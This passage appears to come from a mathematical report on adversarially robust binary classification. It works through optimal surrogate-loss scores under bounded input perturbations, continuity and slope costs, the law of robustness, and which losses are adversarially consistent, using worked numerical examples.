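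This distance is easiest to picture with two heaps of sand of equal weight. A transport plan specifies how to rearrange the first heap into the second. The more familiar Wasserstein distances depend on the average distance the sand travels under the best plan. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the length of the longest trip under the plan that makes that trip as short as possible, ignoring trips made by a zero amount of sand. If every plan has to move a millionth of the sand by 5 metres, the distance is at least 5 metres, however little the rest moves. The longest trip is the right measure here because the attacker's limit applies to each example separately.

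Any particular pair of altered distributions gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk, as in the two-group example. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the best such bound is always exact:

lowest adversarial surrogate risk = the largest value, over all pairs of altered distributions within distance r, of the lowest ordinary surrogate risk.

One can read the two sides as a game in which the classifier commits first on the left and the attacker commits first on the right. By the theorem, neither player gains by moving second. Pydi and Jog, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, had earlier proved the corresponding result for the zero-one loss when the class distributions have densities.

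The proof is hard because the standard duality theorems apply to convex problems, and the adversarial risk need not be convex in the score. Frank and Niles-Weed therefore replace the losses ℓ(f) and ℓ(−f) with two functions. They require only that, at every input and for every probability of label +1, the average of the two functions weighted by that probability is at least the lowest average loss a score could achieve. This relaxed problem is convex, so duality applies. They then show that one solution of the relaxed problem comes from an actual score, so the relaxation does not lower the minimum.

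This solution has a familiar form. Let q(x) be the probability that an input found at x after the optimal attack has label +1. For the logistic loss, an optimal score is

f(x) = ln( q(x) / (1 − q(x)) ).

The log-odds formula applies again, with q, the probability after the attack, in place of p(x). In the two-group example with r − h = 0.1, q equals 0.122 on the left, 0.5 in the middle and 0.878 on the right. The attack determines q only where altered examples land, but a score also needs suitable values at the other points an attacker could try. Frank and Niles-Weed construct a version of q that works everywhere.

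Their version of q does not depend on the loss. For the exponential loss exp(−y f(x)), the best score for a probability q is half the log-odds, so in the two-group example the outer levels are 0.987 and −0.987 instead of 1.974 and −1.974, but the jumps are in the same places. The same conclusion follows from the stacked labellings, because the best labelling at a threshold depends only on the ratio between the penalties for the two mistakes, and changing the loss only changes which threshold has that ratio.

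Li and Telgarsky's result requires a bounded input space and a convex loss with a continuous derivative, but it allows the perturbation set to vary from input to input. Frank and Niles-Weed's result allows unbounded inputs and non-convex losses, but it requires the perturbation set to be a ball of fixed radius. In both results, the function q is only guaranteed to be measurable, so the optimal score can have jumps. According to Frank and Niles-Weed, finding the optimal attack in general remains an open problem.

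### What the optimal labellings look like

Li and Telgarsky's construction starts from a best labelling at every rational threshold. The costs cause no difficulty, because raising the cost of mistakes on one label has the same effect on the choice of labelling as making that label more common. General results about adversarial Bayes classifiers therefore apply at every threshold.

It is not obvious that such classifiers exist. Labellings with lower and lower risk might alternate between the two labels in ever finer stripes, and so not converge to any labelling. The adversarial risk may also be undefined, because calculating it requires the probability of the set of inputs from which the attacker can reach the +1 set. If the attacker may move an input by exactly r, this set can fall outside the Borel sets, the usual class of sets for which probability is defined.

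Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, solve the second problem with a larger class of sets and prove that an optimal classifier exists for balls in any norm. The extended version corrects two errors in the conference paper's theorem statements, one about which sets have a well-defined probability. Pydi and Jog prove that an optimal classifier and an optimal attack both exist when the class distributions have densities. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, avoid the problem of definition by letting the attacker move an input only by distances strictly less than r.

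Bungert and colleagues also rewrite the adversarial zero-one risk as

ordinary error rate + r × perimeter,

where r × perimeter is the probability of drawing an example that the classifier labels correctly but that lies within r of the other label. It acts like a penalty on the length of the boundary, weighted by how much data lies nearby. By submodularity, the union and the intersection of two adversarial Bayes classifiers are again adversarial Bayes classifiers. Bungert and colleagues deduce that there is a largest +1 set among the optimal ones, which contains all the others, and a smallest one, which all the others contain.

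The penalty also favours smooth boundaries. For Euclidean distance, Bungert and colleagues prove that at least one optimal labelling has a boundary with a tangent everywhere, whose direction changes by at most a constant times the cube root of the distance travelled. The result holds for any data distribution, including a finite set of points, and even if the best labelling without an attacker has a very irregular boundary. They do not claim that the exponent 1/3 is the best possible.

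Awasthi and colleagues describe regularity differently. Suppose an input x is labelled +1, but every ball of radius r containing x also contains inputs labelled −1. Relabelling all such inputs as −1 never increases the risk. Any +1 example that the attacker could move to x could already be moved to a −1 input, so it was already an error. The change creates no errors on −1 examples, because it only removes +1 inputs that the attacker could move them to. Awasthi and colleagues use this to prove that some optimal labelling always exists in which every input labelled +1 lies in a ball of radius r whose points are all labelled +1.

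On a line, a ball of radius r is an interval of length 2r. Frank proves that if the inputs have a density, we may take the +1 set to consist of intervals longer than 2r, separated by gaps longer than 2r. So an optimal score on a line does not need peaks or dips narrower than 2r. One of Frank's examples, with particular numbers filled in, shows how such a peak flattens. Let the labels be equally likely and both classes be Gaussian with mean 0, with standard deviation 1 for +1 examples and 2 for −1 examples. Without an attacker, the optimal score is 0.693 − 0.375u², which has a rounded peak at 0. With an attacker at r = 0.5, the level set shrinks as the threshold t rises to 0.102, where it still extends from −2.26 to 2.26. Above that threshold, labeling everything −1 is better. So the optimal score is flat at 0.102 across this interval and falls continuously on either side.

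These labellings approach the ordinary ones as the attacker weakens. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, prove that, under conditions on the data distribution, optimal +1 sets converge in Hausdorff distance to the best +1 set without an attacker as r goes to zero. This means that no part of either set, however small, can remain far from the other set. If p(x) varies smoothly, the ordinary level sets at two different thresholds have separate boundaries, which suggests that a weak attacker cannot force a large jump.

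### When the best labelling is unique

With an attacker, we can no longer treat two labellings as the same when they differ only on a set of inputs with probability zero. If we relabel a single point in the middle of a large +1 region as −1, every +1 example within r of that point becomes an error, even though the point itself has probability zero.

Frank therefore proposes a different definition of uniqueness. Take two optimal labellings, keep the labels on which they agree, and choose the labels of all other inputs freely. If every labelling we can make in this way is still optimal, the two are equivalent up to degeneracy. When this holds for every pair of optimal labellings, Frank calls the adversarial Bayes classifier unique up to degeneracy.

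In one of Frank's examples, 10% of the inputs are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25 and always have the label −1. The other 90% are spread evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1 and always have the label +1. For r = 0.15, it is optimal to label everything +1, which gives an adversarial error rate of 10%. But between −0.1 and 0.1 the labels do not matter:

- No +1 example can get there, since the nearest ones are 0.25 from the centre and can move only 0.15.
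- Every −1 example that starts there can leave, since the zone is only 0.2 wide and the attacker can choose between points up to 0.3 apart.

We can relabel any part of the zone, however irregular, without changing the adversarial error rate of 10%. Apart from such relabellings, the optimal labelling in this example is unique. The choice of labels in the zone does affect the error rate without an attack, which falls from 10% to 6% if we label the whole zone −1.

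In another of Frank's examples, uniqueness fails for every positive radius. Inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the probability of label +1 is 1/4 up to 0 and 3/4 beyond it. For any radius r up to 1/3, an optimal labelling can have its boundary anywhere between −r and r. These labellings are not equivalent up to degeneracy, because a labelling that alternates finely between the two labels on the interval from −r to r has a higher risk than any of them.

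This is the two-group example without a gap and with noisier labels, so we can write down the whole optimal score. It is 0 between −r and r, ln(3(1 − 2r)) on one side of that interval, and the negative of that value on the other. The outer levels reach 0 at r = 1/3. According to Frank, giving every input the same label is optimal at that radius and above.

The flat stretch and the failure of uniqueness have the same cause. If an optimal score is flat at a level c, cutting it just below and just above c gives two labellings that differ on the whole flat region, and both are optimal at c in the limit. In a related result, Frank shows that for data with a density, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack puts no examples at points where the two labels are equally likely. In the two-group example with r − h = 0.1, the optimal attack puts 18%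 of all examples at such points.

### Smooth boundaries and discontinuous scores

The continuity of the optimal score depends on how the boundary moves as the threshold changes. The regularity results describe the boundary's shape at a single threshold, so they do not imply that the score is regular.

In a second result, Bungert and colleagues write the labels as 0 and 1, allow the classifier to output any number between 0 and 1, and use the absolute difference between output and label as the loss. This loss weights both kinds of mistake equally at every threshold, so the same labellings are optimal at every threshold. A function that equals 1 on an optimal set and 0 elsewhere is then an optimal score. We can choose an optimal set with a smooth boundary, but the score still jumps from 0 to 1 all along it. The loss causes this jump, which would occur even without an attacker.

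The attacker can also make the optimal score discontinuous under the logistic loss. Suppose the inputs fill two squares in the plane, side by side and 2h apart, and the label is +1 with probability 0.1 in the left square and 0.9 in the right one. Let r = h, so that the reaches of the two squares touch along a segment halfway between them. By the argument about the lowest and highest scores in each perturbation set, every optimal score equals −2.197 just to the left of this segment and 2.197 just to the right. The score therefore jumps by 4.394 across the segment, and the boundary for every threshold between these two values includes the segment.

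## How closely continuous scores approach the optimum, and at what cost

Even when every optimal score jumps, continuous scores can come as close to the minimum adversarial risk as we like. Li and Telgarsky prove this under their assumptions on the perturbation sets:

inf over continuous g of R(g) = inf over measurable f of R(f),

where R is the adversarial surrogate risk. "Inf" stands for infimum, the largest number that no risk falls below. It need not be the risk of any particular score. In the two-group example with r = h, both sides equal 0.325. A discontinuous score has exactly this risk, while a continuous score can have a risk of 0.33 or 0.326 but never 0.325 itself.

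### The proof

Without an attacker, the result follows from Lusin's theorem: any measurable function agrees with some continuous function except on a set of inputs with very small probability. If the scores are bounded, such a rare disagreement adds little to the expected loss.

This argument fails when there is an attacker, who can move many examples into a very small region, as with the single relabelled point earlier. Li and Telgarsky therefore allow the score to be wrong on a few examples and make it exactly right on the whole perturbation set of every other example.

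They start with labellings. Take any measurable labelling, and let A be the set of inputs whose whole perturbation set has the label −1, and B the set of inputs whose whole perturbation set has the label +1. From any other input the attacker can reach both labels, so it causes an error whatever the true label is, and a continuous replacement cannot do worse there. For A and B the proof has three steps:

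1. Choose a compact set K₋ inside A and a compact set K₊ inside B, each of which leaves out less than ε/2 of the probability. (For subsets of ordinary space, compact means closed and bounded.)
2. Let P(K₋) and P(K₊) be the sets of all points that the attacker can reach from K₋ and K₊. The assumptions on the perturbation sets make both of them compact. They have no point in common, because every point of P(K₋) has the label −1 and every point of P(K₊) has the label +1.
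3. Two compact sets with no common point lie some positive distance δ apart. Urysohn's lemma then supplies a continuous function g that equals −1 on P(K₋) and +1 on P(K₊).

In ordinary space we can write g down. If a(u) is the distance from u to P(K₋) and b(u) the distance from u to P(K₊), then

g(u) = (a(u) − b(u)) / (a(u) + b(u))

has the required values, and its slope is at most 2/δ. In the two-group example with r = h, the two reaches touch at 0. If we give up the inputs within δ/2 of each group's inner edge, the remaining reaches are δ apart, and g is a straight line from −1 to +1 across the space between them. The inputs we gave up have probability δ/2.

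To get from labellings to scores, Li and Telgarsky stack such functions. Let f be an optimal score, and cap it at −M and M, with M large enough that capping adds at most ε/3 to the risk. Choose finitely many thresholds −M = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_k = M, so close together that the loss changes by at most ε/3 from one to the next. Cutting f at t_i gives a labelling, and the three steps turn it into a continuous function g_i. The stacked score is

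g = −M + Σ (t_i − t_{i−1}) (g_i + 1)/2.

Each term adds its full step where g_i = 1 and adds nothing where g_i = −1.

Suppose the lowest score of a +1 example under attack lies between t_j and t_{j+1}. Then the cuts at t₁, …, t_j all label its whole perturbation set +1. Unless the example was excluded at one of these cuts, g₁, …, g_j all equal 1 on that set, so g is at least t_j there. The worst-case score therefore drops by at most one step, which raises the loss by at most ε/3. The argument for −1 examples is the same with the signs reversed. For the excluded examples, the loss may rise from its value at M to its value at −M, so the proof makes their total probability small enough that they add less than ε/3 to the risk. Altogether the risk rises by less than ε.

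If f jumps by 4.394, any continuous function, including the stacked score, differs from f by at least 2.197 somewhere near the jump. The proof allows this as long as it happens only in places that few examples can be moved to.

Continuous classifiers also come arbitrarily close to the lowest adversarial risk over measurable classifiers when there are more than two labels. This follows from a duality theorem in earlier work by García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, which they restate in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023). Their classifiers output a probability for each label, and the loss is one minus the probability of the correct label. The theorem expresses the lowest risk as one minus a supremum over continuous functions.

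### Open perturbation sets can leave a gap

Li and Telgarsky assume that each perturbation set is closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary points. This assumption matters, as a small counterexample shows. (The counterexample and the slope calculations further down are original to this report.)

Suppose the input is −r or r with equal probability. The label is +1 with probability 0.1 at −r and 0.9 at r. The attacker can move an input by any distance strictly less than r, so the perturbation sets are the disjoint open intervals (−2r, 0) and (0, 2r). A score that equals −2.197 to the left of 0 and 2.197 to the right has an adversarial logistic risk of 0.325.

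Now let g be continuous, and write c for its value at 0. The attacker can't move either input to 0 itself, but it can get as close as it likes, and the scores there are as close to c as it likes. So for both inputs the lowest score is at most c and the highest is at least c. The average loss is therefore at least

½ ln(1 + exp(−c)) + ½ ln(1 + exp(c)),

which is never below ln 2 = 0.693. The constant score 0 attains this value. Continuity costs 0.368 here, and no amount of steepness reduces the cost.

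If the intervals are closed, both contain 0, so the same argument applies to every score, continuous or not. The measurable optimum rises to 0.693, the same as the continuous optimum, which does not change.

The same thing happens in general. For a continuous score, the worst loss over an open ball equals the worst loss over the closed ball of the same radius, so the best continuous risk is the same for open and closed balls. By Li and Telgarsky's result, it equals the best measurable risk for closed balls. With open balls, the best continuous risk therefore exceeds the best measurable risk by exactly the difference between the closed-ball and open-ball optima.

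García Trillos and colleagues compare the open-ball and closed-ball optima for their own loss. In one example, two points have different classes, there is no label noise, and the radius is half the distance between the points. The lowest risk is 0 with open balls and 1/2 with closed balls. They also prove that the two optima agree for all but at most countably many radii. The same result can be shown directly for the logistic loss. The open ball of radius r contains every smaller closed ball and lies inside the closed ball of radius r, so the open-ball optimum lies between the closed-ball optima at r and at any smaller radius. The two can therefore differ at r only if the closed-ball optimum jumps there. Since the closed-ball optimum never decreases as the radius grows, it has at most countably many jumps.

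In the two-point example, the closed-ball optimum jumps from 0.325 to 0.693 at a single radius. In the two-group example, where the inputs are spread out, it rises continuously between the same values, so open intervals cause no gap at any radius. The open-ball model is common (Bungert and colleagues use it), but the choice between open and closed balls matters only if the radius falls exactly at a jump, which is unlikely.

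Li and Telgarsky's condition that P(x) must not suddenly include far-off points is called upper hemicontinuity. It means that if an open region U contains all of P(x), it also contains P(x′) for every x′ close enough to x. Without this assumption, the set of points reachable from a compact set might not be compact. For example, suppose the inputs fill the interval from 1 to 2, and the attacker must move x = 1 to 5 and every other x to x − 1. Each perturbation set is a single point and therefore closed, but their union is the interval from 0 to 1 without 0, plus the point 5. If another group of inputs can reach 0, the distance between the two reachable sets is zero.

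This assumption seems less essential than closedness. In the example, we can exclude the inputs within a small distance of 1, and the points reachable from the remaining inputs then form a compact set. A version of Lusin's theorem for set-valued functions allows the same repair whenever P(x) is closed and depends measurably on x.

García Trillos and colleagues prove that an optimal classifier exists by approximating the usual attacker, who can move an input up to a distance r without penalty but no further. They use a sequence of attackers who can move inputs beyond r, with a penalty that rises continuously with distance and becomes steeper along the sequence. Against each of these attackers, some continuous classifier is exactly optimal. In the limit, where inputs cannot move beyond r, the proof still guarantees a measurable optimal classifier, but not a continuous one.

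### What a limited slope costs

We can calculate how steep a continuous score has to be to come within ε of the optimum in the two-group example with r = h, where every optimal score jumps from −2.197 to 2.197 at 0. Li and Telgarsky's theorem does not give this steepness.

Replace the jump by a straight ramp from −2.197 at −d to 2.197 at d, where d is at most 2r and at most 1. Consider a right-hand input at a distance v from its group's inner edge. The attacker can push it as far left as v. If v is less than d, a +1 example there gets a score of 2.197v/d instead of 2.197. For −1 examples nothing changes, because the attacker could already reach a score of 2.197 and still can. The excess risk is therefore

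0.9 × ∫ from 0 to d of [ ln(1 + exp(−2.197v/d)) − 0.105 ] dv = 0.198d,

where 0.105 is the loss at a score of 2.197. The left-hand group gives the same result by symmetry. The ramp has slope L = 2.197/d, so we can also write the excess risk as 0.435/L. A slope of 43.5 brings the risk within 0.01 of the optimum, and a slope of 435 brings it within 0.001.

Some other score with the same maximum slope might do better than the ramp, so 0.435/L is only an upper bound on the smallest achievable excess risk. To find a lower bound, we use the symmetry of the example, which is unchanged if we mirror the inputs and swap the labels. Because the loss is convex, averaging a score with its mirrored and sign-flipped copy increases neither its risk nor its maximum slope, so we may assume that the score is 0 at 0. At a point v > 0, the score is then at most Lv, and the attacker can reduce the score of any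 input that started at h + v to at most that value. Adding up the smallest possible losses gives an excess risk of at least 0.241/L for every score with slope at most L, provided L is at least 2.197. As L grows, the smallest achievable excess risk approaches the upper bound.

The power of L depends on how much data lies near the edges. The table compares three densities at distance t from a group's inner edge, with everything else unchanged.

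| Density near the inner edge | Excess risk of the ramp | Slope for an excess of 0.01 | Slope for an excess of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2t (thins out) | 0.54/L² | 7.3 | 23 |
| 1 (constant) | 0.435/L | 43 | 435 |
| 1/(2√t) (piles up) | 0.442/√L | about 1,950 | about 195,000 |

For any a > 0, a density proportional to t^(a−1) makes the excess shrink like 1/L^a as the slope L grows. If a = 0.1, reducing the excess by a factor of ten takes a slope ten billion times as large. No rate of this kind holds for all distributions, so a theorem as general as Li and Telgarsky's can't include one. Their guarantee for adversarial training has the same problem, because it contains a constant, the complexity of a near-optimal network, that depends on the data in an unknown way.

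When a score's slope is limited, its excess risk grows gradually with r, without a jump at the radius where the optimal score becomes discontinuous. Suppose h = 0.5, the density is constant and the maximum slope is 100. At r = 0.49, a continuous optimal score exists but requires a slope of 220, so a ramp of slope 100 has an excess risk of 0.0009. At r = 0.5, the optimal score is discontinuous, and the ramp's excess risk is 0.0043. A network limited to a slope of 100 can't reach the optimal risk at either radius.

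With the threshold at 0, the ramp's adversarial zero-one risk, unlike its loss, is the lowest possible. It is 0.1 for every d, so even the gentlest ramp allowed makes no more errors than the jump. This is because the attacker can move right-hand inputs only to points that still have a positive score, and left-hand inputs only to points that still have a negative one. The only exceptions are the two inputs exactly at the inner edges, which have probability zero.

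Slope is irrelevant to the zero-one risk. For any closed set F, the score −dist(u, F), where dist(u, F) is the distance from u to F, has slope at most 1. It equals 0 on F and is negative elsewhere. If F is the set of inputs that an optimal labelling marks as +1, and this set is closed, the score makes the same errors as that labelling under attack. Multiplying the score by a thousandth reduces its slope without changing those errors.

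### Steepness and network size

A steep score does not need a large network. With S = 2.197 and L = S/d, the ramp is

f(u) = −S + L max(0, u + d) − L max(0, u − d),

which takes two hidden ReLU units and some constant terms. Making the ramp steeper means making the weights larger, while the number of units stays at two. In one dimension, then, the jump puts no pressure on network size. The known lower bounds on size come from something else, the difficulty of fitting many points in many dimensions with a function of small slope.

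The best-known bound of this kind is the "law of robustness". Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a class of functions with p adjustable parameters and n training examples with D input dimensions. The labels are noisy, and σ² is the average variance of the label at a given input. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability over the training data, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is below σ² by at least γ has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

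(γ/σ) × √(nD/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. With about n parameters, the slope must be of order √D or more. To bring it down to a constant, the class needs about nD parameters. For MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, nD is 47 million.

Besides label noise, the theorem needs two assumptions. The parameters must not be too large (at most polynomial in n and D), and a small change in them must produce only a limited change in the function. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that for any bounded function f with slope at most L,

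Pr( |f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−D t² / (2cL²))

for some constant c. So in high dimensions a function of moderate slope is nearly constant on almost all inputs. Gaussian inputs satisfy this condition, as do inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are coin flips and the function has to match all of them. For a fixed function with slope L, isoperimetry implies that either the share of inputs where it equals +1 or the share where it equals −1 is smaller than about exp(−D/L²). The probability that the function matches n random labels is then at most about exp(−nD/L²). A class of N such functions contains a match with probability at most N exp(−nD/L²), and p bounded parameters amount to about exp(p) distinguishable functions, again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. So a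 match is likely only if p is at least about nD/L².

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is nearly exact. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so we can place a smooth bump of the right height on each training input. The resulting function fits all the labels, keeps its slope below a constant, and uses n(D + 1) parameters.

They also compare the law with experiments, though they stress that the comparison is "highly speculative". Madry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on MNIST to withstand attacks. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If MNIST's effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that robustness needs between 1 and 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion, whereas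 the networks that researchers had trained robustly by 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion.

### What the law leaves out

The law applies to functions whose training error is below the noise level, which means they have memorised some of the noise. An optimal score under attack does not memorise noise. In the two-group example without overlap, the average label is 0.8 on the right and −0.8 on the left. Predicting these averages gives a mean squared error of 0.36, which equals the noise level, so the theorem does not limit how small or flat such a predictor can be. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level may avoid the need for a large network.

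A score can have a large Lipschitz constant and still have a low adversarial risk. In *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) prove that an attack of radius r raises the risk by at most r times the slope of the loss times the slope of the score. A gentle slope is therefore sufficient for robustness, but not necessary. The optimal score at r = 0.49 has slope 220, so the bound on the increase in risk is 108, but the attack does not raise the risk at all because the steep part lies where the attacker cannot move any example. The law of robustness concerns the largest slope anywhere, including in regions that no example can reach.

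Bubeck and Sellke cite a 2019 theorem by Gao and colleagues on a stricter form of robust fitting. If a class of functions can fit every labelling of any n well-separated inputs, and keep each label constant in a neighbourhood of its input, then its VC dimension is at least of order nD. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The theorem avoids the objection about slopes, but it requires a single class to handle every labelling, and real labels are far from arbitrary.

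Some of the law's technical assumptions are hard to remove:

- **Bounded weights.** Bubeck and Sellke show that the law fails without this assumption for networks with three layers. For two layers they left the question open, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) takes up that case.
- **Isoperimetry.** *The Price of Robustness* (2026) compares it with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that the function is bounded. Isoperimetry gives a stronger bound when the slope is below √(D/c), and the argument depends on this advantage. Under a weaker condition known as a Poincaré inequality, Bubeck and Sellke can still prove that the slope is at least of order n√D/p. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, look for a law without the assumption.
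- **The measure of smoothness.** For two-layer networks, the trade-off between size and smoothness disappears if we measure smoothness by the Barron norm, which depends on the weights instead of the largest slope.

Training a very large network and then compressing it into a small one does not help much either. According to Bubeck and Sellke, this improves the trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the large network.

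### How much size and data suffice

Liu and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask what is enough. They study networks whose weights keep the slope below a chosen limit K, and assume that training finds the network with the lowest adversarial risk on n examples. They let K and the network grow with n. A larger K brings the networks closer to the target function, but the wider networks this requires are harder to estimate from the data. With the best balance, the excess risk falls at least as fast as

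n^(−α/(2D + 3α)),

up to a logarithmic factor, where α is the number of derivatives that the target function has. (This holds as long as the attack radius is not too large, and the bound covers any fixed radius.) For α = 1 and D = 10 the exponent is −1/23, so halving the bound takes about 8 million times as much data. These are upper bounds, and real data may be much kinder.

However, Liu and colleagues measure the excess against the best function that is either smooth or computable by one of their networks. They don't estimate how much this benchmark's risk exceeds that of the best measurable score, so their bound omits the extra risk from requiring continuity. The smooth functions alone would be a poor benchmark for a score that jumps. When α is at least 1, these functions have slope at most 1, and in the two-group example with r = h every such score has an excess risk of at least 0.209.

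A separate result on classification errors does include a comparison with all measurable classifiers. It requires p(x) to stay away from one half, and it leaves an error term, proportional to the attack radius, that more data doesn't remove.

In the two-group example, a network with slope limit K can compute a ramp whose slope is a constant fraction of K, so the best such network is within a constant times 1/K of the measurable optimum. In one dimension with α = 1, Liu and colleagues let K grow like n^(2/5). The gap due to continuity then shrinks like n^(−2/5), while their bound on the remaining error shrinks only like n^(−1/5). With a million examples, these factors are 0.004 and 0.063, before constants and logarithms. If the bound reflects what happens in practice, limited data adds far more to a network's error on this problem than continuity does.

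## Why a near-optimal score can still classify badly

Because a network's slope and training data are limited, its adversarial logistic risk is slightly above the minimum. We have yet to see whether a small excess in this risk guarantees a small excess in the error rate.

Without an attacker, a score with near-minimal logistic risk also has a near-minimal error rate. Frank restates a 2006 theorem by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, which for the logistic loss implies that the excess error rate is at most the square root of twice the excess risk. An excess logistic risk of 0.01 therefore guarantees an excess error rate of at most about 0.14, and the excess error rate goes to zero as the excess risk does. With an attacker, this guarantee fails. A score can come as close as we like to the minimum adversarial logistic risk while its error rate under attack stays above the minimum by a fixed amount.

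### A wiggle around zero

In the two-group example with w = r − h = 0.1, the optimal score has three levels, and the middle one is exactly 0, from −0.1 to 0.1. A score of 0 counts as +1, so the optimal score labels this whole middle zone +1. Its adversarial zero-one risk is

0.1 + 0.9w = 0.19.

The 0.1 comes from the minority labels in each group. The other 0.09 comes from the left-hand −1 examples within 0.2 of their inner edge, which the attacker can push into the middle zone. No classifier does better, because the optimal attack moves 18% of all examples into the middle zone, with the two labels equally common at every point, so any labelling gets half of these wrong.

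A network can only approximate this score, because the score jumps at −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the approximation is also slightly off in the middle zone, where it falls in a straight line from δ at −0.1 to −δ at 0.1, for some small positive δ. Every right-hand +1 example within 0.2 of its inner edge can reach the point 0.1, where the score is negative. Every left-hand −1 example within 0.2 of its inner edge can reach −0.1, where the score is positive. The attacker now causes errors in both strips, and the adversarial zero-one risk is

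0.1 + 1.8w = 0.28.

The logistic risk hardly changes. For the examples in the two strips, which make up 18% of the total, the worst-case loss rises from ln 2 to ln(1 + exp(δ)). That adds about 0.09δ to the risk, which goes to zero with δ. (A continuous version also needs steep ramps in place of the two jumps. If they lie just outside the middle zone, they add an amount proportional to their width and prevent none of these errors.)

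| Score between −0.1 and 0.1 | Adversarial logistic risk | Zero-one risk, threshold 0 | Zero-one risk, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 0.4288 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| rises from −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.4288 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| falls from 0.01 to −0.01 | 0.4297 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| falls from 0.1 to −0.1 | 0.4380 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The direction of the slope matters because it determines how many times the label changes. A rising score changes sign once, at 0. A falling score is negative on the far left, positive near −0.1, negative near 0.1 and positive beyond that, so the label changes three times, and the attacker can exploit each change. The logistic loss is lower for the rising score, but only by a tiny amount when δ is small, while the difference in errors is 0.09 however small δ is.

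Any threshold between δ and the outer level of 1.974 fixes this problem, as the last column shows. It labels the whole middle zone −1, and the risk returns to 0.19.

The jumps in the optimal score do not cause this failure. At r = h the score has a larger jump, from −2.197 to 2.197, but no level at 0, and near-optimal scores classify well there. Continuity matters only indirectly, because a continuous score can approximate the three-level optimum but never equal it, and an approximation can classify badly. Any score with exactly the minimum risk classifies optimally at every threshold, by Li and Telgarsky's result on level sets.

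### The same failure with two inputs

Li and Telgarsky give a smaller example with a larger gap. The input is −1 or 1, both labels are equally likely at each input, and the attacker can turn either input into the other. A score of 0 at both inputs minimizes the surrogate risk, at ℓ(0). Labelling both inputs +1 gives the lowest adversarial zero-one risk, 1/2.

Now let the score be ε at 1, −ε at −1, and between these values everywhere else. The attacker can cause every example to be misclassified, so the zero-one risk is 1, which is 1/2 above the optimum. The surrogate risk is ℓ(−ε), which goes to ℓ(0) as ε shrinks. (Li and Telgarsky instead write the average of ℓ(ε) and ℓ(−ε). This looks like a slip, because the attacker can force the larger loss on every example, but the limit is the same.) For the logistic loss and ε = 0.01, the excess surrogate risk is 0.005.

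Here the optimal score is constant and therefore continuous, so the failure can occur without a discontinuity. In both examples, the attacker can make the two labels equally likely in some region. If the labels were equally likely there without an attacker, the score's sign wouldn't matter, because either sign would be wrong half the time. But when there is an attacker, the signs at neighbouring points have to agree. Otherwise the attacker can move each example to a point with the wrong sign, and the classifier errs every time instead of half the time.

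### Losses that rule the wiggle out

Some researchers concluded from failures like these that adversarial training should avoid convex losses. Li and Telgarsky attribute this view to Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) and to several papers by Awasthi and colleagues from 2021 and 2022, which suggest non-convex losses on the grounds that convex losses are not calibrated in the adversarial setting. A loss is calibrated if, for each input and its perturbation set, making the expected loss nearly minimal also makes the expected zero-one loss nearly minimal.

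A loss is adversarially consistent if, for every sequence of scores whose adversarial risk over the whole distribution approaches its minimum, the adversarial zero-one risk of those scores, thresholded at 0, also approaches its minimum. Meunier and colleagues (2022) proved that no convex loss has this property for all distributions, and conjectured that certain shifted, non-convex losses do.

Frank and Niles-Weed settled the matter in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. For continuous losses that never increase with the score and fall to zero, they prove that a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when

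inf over s of [ ½ ℓ(s) + ½ ℓ(−s) ] < ℓ(0).

The left-hand side is the lowest expected loss when the label is a fair coin flip. The condition requires some other score to have a lower expected loss than a score of 0 in this case. A convex loss always violates the condition, because the average of ℓ(s) and ℓ(−s) is at least ℓ(0). For the logistic loss, both sides equal ln 2.

Frank later showed that, without an attacker, a loss is consistent exactly when the lowest expected loss is below ℓ(0) for every probability of label +1 other than 1/2. With an attacker, the only added requirement is that this also hold at 1/2.

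Two losses that meet the stricter condition are:

- The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − s/ρ)), equals 1 for all scores up to 0 and falls in a straight line to 0 at s = ρ. Against a coin flip, a score of 0 has an expected loss of 1, and a score of ρ has an expected loss of 1/2.
- The shifted sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(s − τ)) with τ > 0, is one of those in the conjecture by Meunier and colleagues. For τ = 1, a score of 0 has a loss of 0.731, while against a coin flip the expected loss approaches 1/2 as the score goes to plus or minus infinity.

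Such a loss heavily penalizes scores near zero. In the two-group example with w = 0.1, the three-level score has an adversarial ρ-margin risk of 0.28, provided that its outer levels are at least ρ in size. This risk already includes the errors that small fluctuations in the score would cause. A score that jumps once, from −ρ to ρ at 0, has a risk of 0.19.

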